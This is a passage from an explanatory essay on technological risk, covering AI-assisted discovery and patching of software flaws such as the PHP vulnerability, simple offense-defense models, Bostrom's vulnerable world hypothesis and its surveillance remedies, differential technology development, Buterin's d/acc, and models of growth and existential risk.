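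Estimates of how many servers remained exposed differ by a factor of ten or more. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the Internet, first counted about 45.7 million vulnerable installations and later about 29 million. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* puts the range of estimates at two to five million. Censys may count some repaired servers as vulnerable, because suppliers can repair an old version without changing its version number. It may also miss some vulnerable servers, since 62% of PHP servers do not reveal their version.

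On 19 November, more than half of the exposed servers were still unpatched, according to Censys. If that is right, the window of exposure had lasted at least 33 days, counting from the attempt that Amazon recorded. As with WannaCry, most of the delay came after the patch existed.

### When more searching helps the defender

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) studies a more general form of this problem, in which attackers and defenders both invest more, as they would if AI made it easier for everyone to search for flaws. In its models, the attackers gain at first and the defenders gain later. The paper compares this to guarding a border. When two small armies grow equally, the invader may benefit at first by using gaps that the defender can't cover. Once the defending army can cover the whole border, further growth on both sides favours the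 defender.

A toy model, much simpler than theirs, shows the same pattern for software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each find a share p of them, independently of each other, and defenders fix every flaw they find. An attacker can use a flaw only if attackers have found it and defenders have not, so the number open to attack is

100 × p × (1 − p).

The number open to attack rises from 9 to 25 as p goes from 0.1 to 0.5, then falls back to 9 when p reaches 0.9. If defenders fix only a share r of the flaws they find, the number becomes 100 × p × (1 − rp). The table compares fixing all of those flaws (r = 1), half of them (r = 0.5) and none of them (r = 0), as on a server that nobody updates.

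| Share each side finds (p) | All finds fixed | Half fixed | None fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 | 90 |

Better search tools for both sides can eventually make the program safer only if defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find. The number of open flaws peaks at p = 1/(2r). If r is a half or less, that peak lies at or beyond p = 1, where both sides have found everything, so the number never falls as searching improves.

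In the same model, if defenders find 90% of the flaws while attackers find only 10%, one flaw remains open to attack when defenders repair everything they find, and 5.5 remain when they repair half. Once attackers also find 90%, these figures rise to 9 and 49.5. A programme such as Glasswing therefore gives defenders time, and most of its lasting value depends on how many flaws they repair before attackers catch up.

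The assumption that attackers and defenders search independently may be wrong. Calif and OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day, which suggests that people with similar tools tend to find the same flaws. If attackers and defenders both found the same 90 flaws, repairing all of them would leave none open, and repairing half would leave 45. Overlap therefore helps defenders little unless they repair every flaw they find.

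The model is too favorable to defenders in two other ways. It counts all flaws equally, although a single one may be enough for an attacker, particularly in software as widely used as PHP. It also leaves out the risk that attackers will learn from each new patch before defenders install it.

### Who gains in the long run?

Mozilla is among the optimists. In April 2026 it released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. It argued that the number of flaws in a program is finite and that defenders can now hope to find nearly all of them. Anthropic also expects defenders to benefit more than attackers in the end, after a difficult transition. It compares AI with fuzzers, programs that search for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers became a standard tool of defence, though people once worried that they would mainly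 help attackers.

Firefox is a favourable case, however. Mozilla has paid staff to write patches, and most copies of the browser install them automatically, so r is close to 1. Mozilla's argument also requires programmers to add new flaws more slowly than they remove old ones. AI now writes a growing share of new code, which could make this easier or harder depending on the code's quality.

Wenbo Guo, Yujin Potter and colleagues expect attackers to have the advantage at first, because an attack program can fail many times and still be useful, while a faulty patch may break the software for everyone (*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, 2025). They found that AI was already widely used for attacks but was doing little to help repair flaws and get patches installed. PHP2Shell supports their concern about repair, but it is weaker evidence that attackers are gaining overall,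 because few of the attacks succeeded.

Automated repair is improving. In August 2025 the US Defense Department's research agency held the final of a contest in which AI systems had to secure software without human help. The systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, about 80%. In the toy model, that repair rate (r ≈ 0.8) would leave about 25 flaws open at p = 0.9, half as many as r = 0.5. But real maintainers may have to choose between repairs that each break something, as PHP's developers did, and no one in the contest had to install the patches on millions of neglected servers.

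Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University doubts that there is a single answer to whether AI favours attackers or defenders. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), he lists many ways AI could help either side, from how programmers write software to how quickly people can respond during an attack. The gains may also differ between organisations. Companies that update automatically could become much safer while a hospital with old equipment, or a town whose website nobody maintains, becomes easier to attack. OpenAI has asked whether governments or operators should be allowed to use a flaw to patch their own systems after losing administrative access, and has suggested that continuous scanning might eventually patch vulnerable systems automatically. Automatic patching could protect machines whose owners do nothing, but someone would need permission to change them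 and would have to accept responsibility if the repair failed.

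## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis: what if no defence arrives in time

PHP's developers were able to repair their software, though it took about ten weeks. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if humanity had no defence against an invention that made mass destruction easy.

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity can draw balls but can't put them back, because it can't un-invent a technology. So far nobody has drawn a black ball, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

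Others had made similar arguments before Bostrom. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an online encyclopedia entry, quotes Bertrand Russell's 1945 warning that after the invention of atomic weapons, making great wars rare was not enough and the world had to abolish them.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main thought experiment begins with Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

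Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. Unless he told his colleagues why, they would go on publishing, but telling them would spread the dangerous knowledge. He might persuade the US government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. But the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why, some would work it out, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. Confiscating all glass and batteries would not be much easier. In Bostrom's more hopeful version, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity under constant police surveillance. In the worse one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb, and the survivors' descendants face the same danger once they relearn how to make glass and electricity.

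The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. A one-kiloton explosion releases about 4 trillion joules, which would cost roughly $50,000 as electricity. People also find it hard to predict what nature allows. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer with long experience of naval weapons, said the atomic bomb would never go off.

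Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, but someone who understood the chemistry could start one with a little oxygen and an intense spark. Magnesium burns hot enough to take more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, so the fire might spread across the planet, though Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. The example shows only that people could live with such a weakness for a long time without suspecting it, not that Earth has one.

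### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing highly illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
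- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Today, 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. Humanity could recover from a disaster of this size, so it would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. Bostrom chose this lower threshold because he thinks such a disaster could be bad enough to justify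 drastic precautions.

Civilisation could survive even if the hypothesis is true, since humanity might leave the default condition in time. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, a version of the argument for general readers, takes the same position.

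No ordinary test could settle whether the hypothesis is true. As Nielsen notes, it is about all possible future technologies, and even if a catastrophe happened, that would not show the catastrophe had been nearly inevitable. The historical record helps a little. Suppose people have made 500 million inventions without drawing a black ball. If one invention in 100 million were a black ball, the chance of such a record would be below 1%, so black balls are probably rarer than that. But if one in a billion were, the chance would be 61%, and the next 500 million inventions would still carry a 39% risk of producing a black ball. The 39% figure holds only if new inventions are no more dangerous than old ones, which is doubtful.

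### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom classifies vulnerabilities by who would cause the devastation and why.

| Type | Example | Cause of the devastation | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few people who want mass destruction | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states with a strong incentive to attack | Global governance |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many people, each doing slight damage | Limits that all states agree on and enforce |
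| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Well-meaning people who make a mistake | Better risk assessment and shared caution |

In the "easy nukes" type of vulnerability, the more damage each use of a weapon does, the harder the weapon can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could release a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

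A safe first strike would tempt ordinary leaders as well as fanatics. In the Cold War, missile submarines made it practically impossible to destroy all of an enemy's weapons in a surprise attack. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, warheads were more fragile and launches were very hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have escaped almost unharmed, so each would have had reason to attack out of fear of the other. Watching citizens would not help, because the governments would be the danger. Some authority would have to ban the weapons and inspect every country. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligence could create a similar problem if a developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

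In his "worse global warming" scenario, Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that temperatures would rise by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C. No single polluter could cause the disaster, but each would gain by continuing to pollute. Because emissions build up slowly, governments could punish polluters afterwards without having to monitor everyone in real time.

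"Surprising strangelets" is a scenario in which a physics experiment converts ordinary matter into a form that consumes the planet, much like the collider disaster Kent discusses. Existing analysis puts the chance at practically zero, so the main worry is an error in the analysis. A disaster is of this type only if the people responsible were willing to proceed even if all their rivals had cooperated. An atomic test that ignited the atmosphere would be a borderline case, because rivalry might have contributed as well as error. If the wartime physicists had found a 1% risk that would take ten years to rule out, they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

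### Four possible responses

Humanity could respond by restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals much more effectively or creating strong global governance. Bostrom finds the first two insufficient as general solutions.

Stopping all technological development would require almost everyone in the world to stop inventing. Success would mean permanent stagnation, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. He does favour restraint on particular technologies, such as laser enrichment of uranium, where slightly cheaper nuclear power would not be worth making nuclear weapons easier to build. He also wants protective technologies to advance faster than dangerous ones. But if attackers keep the advantage however advanced technology becomes, this only delays the danger.

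Changing people's motives would do little against weapons that anyone can make. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from such weapons by only 5 or 10%. Suppose there are 8,000 such people, one in a million. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, so suppose the number is between 1 and 8,000 and is equally likely to fall within any doubling, such as 1 to 2 or 1,000 to 2,000. Reducing the attackers to 4,000 helps only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000, which has a probability of log 2 ÷ log 8,000, or about 8%. Persuasion is more promising when only a few governments have the weapon, or when careful hiring can keep dangerous people out of the few laboratories able to make it.

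Bostrom is left with preventive policing, the ability to stop anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings as they arrive and forwards anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. The software also blurs intimate images and can hide faces until investigators need them. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how people could use such a system.

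Even a very accurate system would make many errors. Suppose it detects 99.9% of the 8,000 attackers and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 of the other eight billion people. It would flag about 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every attacker. Bostrom thinks that if attacks had already destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. The system would also miss eight attackers, which civilisation could survive if each bombed a city, but not if each released a pathogen that killed billions.

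With a weapon of that kind, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others. This is one reason Bostrom thinks some vulnerabilities would require strong global governance as well. He believes monitoring and global governance together could protect against most vulnerabilities.

### Why not wait until the danger is clear?

Bostrom argues that governments act too slowly to wait for a specific danger before adopting intrusive measures. They feared nuclear war for decades and could have greatly reduced the danger by giving up most of their weapons, but they spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear forces. A new danger might leave much less time. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone might use it to kill millions. A surveillance system takes years to build, so it would have to exist before the danger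 appeared.

This version of the case for safeguards first is especially demanding, because people would have to build the safeguard before they knew what danger it was for. Bostrom suggests building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch the system on.

### What Bostrom does and does not endorse

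Bostrom claims that the hypothesis gives people a reason to strengthen preventive policing and global governance, and that the more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger the reason. He also briefly mentions the dangers of doing so. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to express unusual opinions. If a harmful ideology took over a world government, there might be no other country left to show that a better system was possible. He does not say whether the reasons for these measures outweigh the reasons against them.

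Bostrom thinks it might be wise to begin with limited measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories, stricter checks on buyers of biological supplies and better systems for whistleblowers. He warns that these would protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only temporarily.

Some readers mistakenly think Bostrom recommends universal surveillance. This is understandable, because he writes in the paper's summary that to be able to deal with easy weapons in general, civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". This is a claim about what full protection would require, and it is almost true by definition. If thousands of people want to use a weapon that anyone can make from common materials, threats don't deter them and no defence works, then someone has to catch them beforehand. The claim doesn't establish that any real technology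 will ever meet all these conditions. A dangerous pathogen might not, for example, if cheap vaccines or good respirators could stop it.

### Does the urn mislead?

Several participants in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, an online discussion of the paper, object to the urn metaphor. One points out that drawing some balls makes others lighter in colour, as a century of medical progress has reduced the danger of a pandemic. Another thinks all the balls are grey, since no technology arrives without a context.

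These comments improve the metaphor but do not refute the hypothesis. Bostrom himself says that a vulnerability opens when a danger appears and closes when an affordable defence does. He also suggests making the urn more realistic, for example by giving the balls textures that hint at their colour. The hypothesis would be false if defences always arrived early enough, but showing that they sometimes do does not refute it.

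*Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, a draft paper its author introduces in the same discussion, replaces the urn with a search through unknown territory. Each step might reveal something valuable or prove fatal, and nobody can work out the best strategy without knowing how the dangers are distributed. The draft also proposes a "fragile world hypothesis", in which a complex society collapses because many failures interact, without any black ball. If this is right, it adds another danger that monitoring individuals would do little to prevent.

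A bolder argument for faster progress assumes that every dangerous technology has an antidote. Suppose an urn contains one black ball, representing the technology, and one white ball, representing its antidote. Drawing them one at a time carries a 50% chance of getting the black ball first, but drawing both at once is safe. On this view, more researchers working faster would shorten the periods when a dangerous technology exists without its antidote.

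Faster research can shorten the wait for a defence to be invented, but people remain exposed until it is distributed. Suppose a defence is invented ten years after the weapon and takes another eight years to reach most people. Doubling the speed of research would cut the first delay to five years, but the total period of exposure would fall only from 18 years to 13 unless distribution also sped up. Vaccines and software patches can both take a long time to distribute. A defence may also have to work everywhere, since the weapon may need only one user, and no one has shown that a defence is possible against every danger.

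Another participant in the discussion complains that Bostrom ignores space settlement as an alternative to global dictatorship. Distant settlements might keep humanity alive, though others reply that they would not protect against some threats, such as a hostile superintelligence. They would also not protect the people on Earth, so they address extinction more than devastation as Bostrom defines it.

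### The friendly world hypothesis

Nielsen calls the opposite view the "friendly world hypothesis", which is that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. If this is true, societies can let science advance freely and restrict only obviously harmful applications, as they did with leaded petrol and asbestos. Nielsen assumed something like this for most of his life but now has doubts. He finds that many technology enthusiasts take the hypothesis for granted and decline to argue for it.

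This view challenges the vulnerable world hypothesis more directly than complaints about the urn do, but it is not the exact opposite of the hypothesis, and Nielsen sees a range of positions between the two. His version is about the end of civilisation, while Bostrom's is about a disaster as bad as the loss of 15% of humanity. Both could be true if some future technology were almost certain to kill two billion people but very unlikely to kill the rest.

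### Could the remedy be worse than the danger?

Other objections concern only the remedy. One participant in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* doubts that humanity can leave the default condition, because everyone outside a rising world power would feel threatened and attack it. Another doubts that monitors could recognise dangerous software, since they often could not tell what a stranger's program does. These are good reasons to doubt the proposal would work, but if the objections are right, a vulnerable world would be in even more danger.

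The more serious worry is that a global surveillance state might be the greater existential risk. Governments have killed many millions of their own citizens, and this one would have no rival, and its victims would have nowhere to flee. It would have to stay in power to keep protecting people, which would give it a reason to crush dissent and suppress any invention that threatened its position. It might develop terrible weapons for the same purpose. Its repression could also make more people want to destroy it at any cost.

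Even a government with enough power to prevent a catastrophe might not use it well, since many states subsidise pollution they could easily tax. For the purposes of the hypothesis alone, Bostrom accepts that one dominant superpower could impose the necessary measures on everyone else. His argument does not require the superpower to be legitimate or accountable.

Whether surveillance is worth building depends heavily on guesses. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a vulnerability that only surveillance can stop, and surveillance would succeed 80% of the time. It would then have an 8% chance of preventing devastation (0.1 × 0.8). If building the surveillance system created more than an 8% chance of a permanent global tyranny, and the tyranny were as bad as the devastation, the world would be worse off. The tyranny could be worse, because humanity might recover from the loss of 15% of its people.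 Bostrom's low threshold for devastation therefore makes his hypothesis easier to believe but weakens the case for surveillance, which might cause irreversible harm.

Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much worse one that frightened governments would build in a crisis. He adds that designers could divide control, so that several independent bodies had to approve each use and officials saw only the information they needed. Neither reply shows that the risk would be small, and he leaves open whether anyone could build such a system in practice.

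### Surveillance that protects liberty

Nielsen calls his approach to the same problem "provably beneficial surveillance". He wants a system that detects and suppresses catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to pursue most science. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

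He observes that Apple has more information about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, had about most citizens, yet technology companies seem to have done individuals relatively little harm. This is only mildly encouraging, because Apple cannot imprison anyone, and a system meant to stop mass murderers would need that power. He argues more convincingly that few people have tried to design surveillance to benefit those under it. Existing systems usually have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among organisations with different motives, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

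Dividing control protects against corruption, but it also blocks more genuine alarms. If three independent bodies must all approve an action and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is 0.1% (0.1^3). But if each also has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a genuine alarm, together they will block about 14% of genuine alarms (1 − 0.95^3). That would be far too many if a single attack could kill billions. Independence is also hard to guarantee, since a government that controls the police may be able to replace all three bodies at once. Nielsen has not yet proposed a design that solves these problems, and he suspects there are other ways out of a vulnerable world.

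## Speeding up defence on purpose: differential technology development

Developing defences sooner is a less drastic approach than mass surveillance, which is a remedy for a world in which no other defence arrives in time. In ancient China, the followers of Mo Zi tried to make aggressive war impractical by developing siege defences and teaching them to cities under attack. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks this may be the earliest attempt to speed up some technologies to reduce the harm from others.

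Bostrom gave the modern version its name, differential technological development, in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He wanted people to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce other dangers. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He considered research that helps attackers and defenders equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country did it and gained an advantage over its enemies.

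Bostrom returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Ord endorsed it in *The Precipice*. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) then set it out for governments and other research funders. The paper presents it as one way to generate policy options, which still need a broader assessment. The approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and the paper concludes that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024), renames the approach but keeps the conclusion.

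### Four kinds of technology

Sandbrink and colleagues classify technologies by their effect on a particular risk. The examples here come from Sandberg, who was one of the co-authors.

| Kind | Effect on the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Creates a danger or makes it worse | Methods that make a dangerous virus spread more easily |
| Safety | Changes the risky technology so that it does less harm | Carbon capture at a power station |
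| Defensive | Reduces the harm without changing the risky technology | A vaccine against a whole class of viruses |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of fossil fuels |

One technology can belong to several of these categories. Nuclear power is a substitute for coal if the risk is climate change, but it increases the risk of nuclear proliferation because reactors produce plutonium. The boundaries are also blurred. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive technologies, though they are parts of the car.

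Safety technologies tend to work badly when engineers add them late. Sandberg's example is the permissive action link, the lock on nuclear weapons that Kennedy ordered in 1962. Military officers' resentment delayed the locks for years, and someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

Substitutes have the advantage that people may adopt them for their own reasons. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number sold has doubled. After ten doublings, a panel costs about 11% of the original price (0.8^10). Early buyers, who paid high prices, therefore helped solar power compete with coal sooner. A government could do the same for protective equipment by placing large orders before there is much private demand.

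### Two ways to shorten the window

If a dangerous capability reaches many users in 2030 and a defence protects most people by 2033, the window of exposure lasts three years. Speeding up the defence or delaying the capability can shorten it.

| Change | Capability spreads | Defence in place | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2030 | 2033 | 3 years |
| Defence two years sooner | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
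| Capability two years later | 2032 | 2033 | 1 year |
| Both | 2032 | 2031 | none |

Either change alone has the same effect on the risk. If 1,000 actors each have a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk under the formula given earlier is about 3% for a three-year window and 1% for a one-year window.

Delaying a capability by two years postpones its benefits by the same amount, and every group that could develop it has to cooperate. If ten groups each independently have a 90% chance of cooperating, the chance that all of them do is only 35% (0.9^10). Speeding up a defence costs research money, but one willing funder can start the work. If ten funders each independently have just a 10% chance of paying for it, the chance that at least one does is 65% (1 − 0.9^10).

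Sandberg connects this contrast to the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of many people can take a harmful step, somebody will probably misjudge it and go ahead, even if all of them mean well. The same effect helps a beneficial project, which can go ahead even if most funders wrongly reject it.

However, starting a project is easier than finishing it. A single funder can pay to design a vaccine but not to distribute it to everyone, and money can't shorten every step of a trial. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their technology forward by a decade or more, but both took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race, and few defences will get that much money.

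Delay shortens the window only if work on the defence continues while the capability is held back, as it does in the table. If researchers need the capability in order to build the defence, as Drexler expected with active shields, postponing it from 2030 to 2032 also moves the defence from 2033 to 2035, and the window is still three years long. A delay is most useful when defenders can make progress without the dangerous technology, as they can with better ventilation against airborne disease.

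Sandberg's review of past bans suggests that they tend to work if the technology needs large, visible facilities, if few people want it, or if a single authority can decide on the ban and enforce it. In 1995, governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and there seems to have been little interest in building them since. American export controls on encryption largely failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy. Delay is therefore more promising for uranium enrichment than for software. None of the bans he studied was completely effective, so delay is most promising where it can be combined with steady work on defence.

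An early version of *Differential technology development* notes that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread. Low-emission energy, for example, became competitive long after fossil fuels were in use everywhere.

### Buterin's case for decentralised defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, brought a version of the idea to a wider audience in November 2023 with his essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" for acceleration. He was responding partly to technology enthusiasts who wanted to accelerate everything. He named four fields in which to build defences:

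- **Large-scale physical defence**, including infrastructure that keeps working when central systems fail.
- **Biological defence**, such as air filtration, rapid tests and vaccines.
- **Cyber defence**, meaning software and hardware that are hard to break into.
- **Information defence**, which helps people to judge what is true, for example through notes that users add to misleading posts.

Buterin separates cyber defence from information defence because people usually agree on who the attacker is when someone breaks into a computer, but often disagree about which claims are misinformation.

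He prefers decentralised defences because he considers concentrated power itself a danger. An authority that decides who is a threat may decide badly, or come under the control of people who would abuse it. Clean air protects everyone in a room without anyone having to identify the attacker. He also argues that easily defended places, such as mountainous Switzerland, have made it easier for people to govern themselves. His approach is almost the opposite of Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, which depends on watching everyone and trusting the watchers.

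This preference is reasonable where a defence works for each person who adopts it. It is harder to justify where people who don't adopt it can endanger everyone else, for example by going unvaccinated or neglecting their servers. Some defences also need a small group to work in secret for a while. Publishing the PHP flaws as soon as researchers found them would have been more open, but it would have given attackers about ten weeks to exploit them before a patch was available.

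In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin accepted that building defences might not be enough if superintelligence arrived soon. He suggested making people legally liable for harm from AI and, if that proved too weak, preparing a worldwide "soft pause" that would let governments cut the computing power available for AI by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. Although Buterin strongly advocates decentralised defence, the safeguard he wanted in reserve would delay AI and depend on central institutions.

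### How much warning would defenders get?

A defence can start earlier if someone sees the danger before it spreads. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that this is likely for AI. Training a model to a given standard becomes cheaper every year because chips improve and programmers find more efficient methods. More people can then afford a model as good as last year's best, which the paper calls the access effect. The same improvements also let the biggest spenders train a better model than before, which it calls the performance effect. The companies that spend most on computing therefore tend to discover each new capability first, including dangerous ones, and others can reproduce it later.

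The cost of training a model can fall quickly. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. If the cost of a $100 million model fell at the same rate, someone with $500,000 could train an equally good one four years later. Nobody knows whether the cost of large models will fall that fast, so this only illustrates how a gap of a few years might arise between an expensive model and a much cheaper equivalent.

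Pilz and colleagues call the time between discovery and spread a "critical period". In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and co-authors considered how to use such a period. They distinguish changing what AI systems can do from adapting society to systems that already exist. Adaptation can prevent harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage. For AI-assisted fraud, this might mean tougher penalties, banks that hold suspicious transfers for a day, and compensation for victims. In 2025, Helen Toner of Georgetown University coined the term "adaptation buffer" for much the same interval. She argued that as a capability gets cheaper, preventing its spread would require ever more intrusive control, so governments would do better to use the interval to prepare.

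The interval can also be much shorter than falling costs alone would imply. It ends immediately if a company publishes its model's weights, and it can end without anyone noticing if spies steal them. The interval is useful only if the company tests for the capability and tells people who can act. A company with competitors may have reasons to do neither, so Pilz and colleagues want governments to require testing and set up ways to share the results. In 2026, only weeks separated Mythos Preview from a rival model that could complete the same simulated attack. The rival came from another very large company, though, so the short gap is little evidence of when small groups will be able to train such a model themselves.

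Whether the warning is long enough depends on the field. Two years would be ample for most software patches, but not for getting a new vaccine to most of the world, as COVID-19 showed. Pilz and colleagues expect that leading companies could use their better models to protect people against weaker ones, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. They warn that this may fail in biotechnology, where an attacker may have a large advantage even over a defender with a better model.

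### Can faster growth make people safer?

Some economists have asked whether society should speed up all technological development, including that of dangerous technologies. Leopold Aschenbrenner published a model of this question in 2020 and later developed it with Philip Trammell under the title *Existential Risk and Growth*. In the model, better technology makes people richer but can also raise the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe. People can lower the risk by giving up some consumption to pay for safety.

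As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption adds less to their wellbeing and they have more to lose by dying, so they spend a growing share of their resources on safety. The yearly risk rises at first and later falls. Faster growth can make the early years more dangerous, but it also brings forward the time when society is rich enough to make itself safe.

This can reduce the total risk. Suppose the dangerous stage would last 100 years, with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk over that stage would be about 18% (1 − 0.998^100). Now suppose growth is twice as fast, so the stage lasts 50 years.

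| Growth | Length of dangerous stage | Yearly risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 years | 0.2% | 18% |
| Twice as fast | 50 years | 0.3% | 14% |
| Twice as fast | 50 years | 0.5% | 22% |

Doubling the speed helps if the yearly risk less than doubles. Whether it would help in practice depends on several assumptions.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, explains that people in models of growth and risk turn to safety more strongly the faster extra consumption loses its value. Clancy, in *when technology goes bad*, gives an example from the economist Charles Jones, in which AI raises yearly growth in income per person from 2% to 10% but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. After 20 years, people would be almost seven times as rich, compared with about one and a half times at normal growth, but the chance that everyone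 had been killed by then would be 18%. Someone who always wants much more might accept that gamble, but the extra income would not be worth the risk to someone already comfortable.

Another assumption is that safety spending can reduce risk faster than technology increases it. If risk grows much faster than any affordable precaution can reduce it, becoming richer does not help.

The model also assumes that somebody chooses sensibly for society as a whole. Clancy cites evidence that rich countries have been moving towards safety, such as the growing share of research devoted to health and the rising cost of complying with safety and environmental rules. But health care mostly protects the people who buy it, while protection from a global catastrophe also benefits those who did not pay, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others. Governments' reluctance to pay for pandemic preparedness,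 even after COVID-19, is a bad sign. Institutions may also be too slow to keep up with very fast technological progress, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares to living through the last century's changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The last assumption in the calculation above is that risk builds up year by year, like the chance of nuclear war. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Bostrom's term "state risk" for this, and contrasts it with "step risk", which comes from a single event such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Getting through a dangerous period quickly reduces state risk but not step risk, which is higher if we reach the event unprepared.

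McAleese uses this distinction to ask whether people should want superintelligence sooner or later. A safe superintelligence might remove most other existential risks, which was Bostrom's reason in 2002 for wanting it early. But McAleese guesses that each extra year of AI safety research would reduce the danger from superintelligence by about one percentage point. Delay would then lower the total risk unless other existential risks totalled more than about 1% a year. Ord's estimates for everything except AI add up to roughly 9% over a century, or about 0.09% a year, so delay is clearly better on these figures. That guess of one percentage point is very uncertain, but it would have to be more than ten times too high to reverse the result.

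### When does faster science stop paying?

Clancy, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used forecasts and historical data to compare the benefits and dangers of speeding up science, which brings both forward. He estimated how much science has added to people's incomes and health, and expressed both in a common unit of wellbeing. He then subtracted the expected harm of a future "time of perils", in which advances in biology let more people design dangerous viruses.

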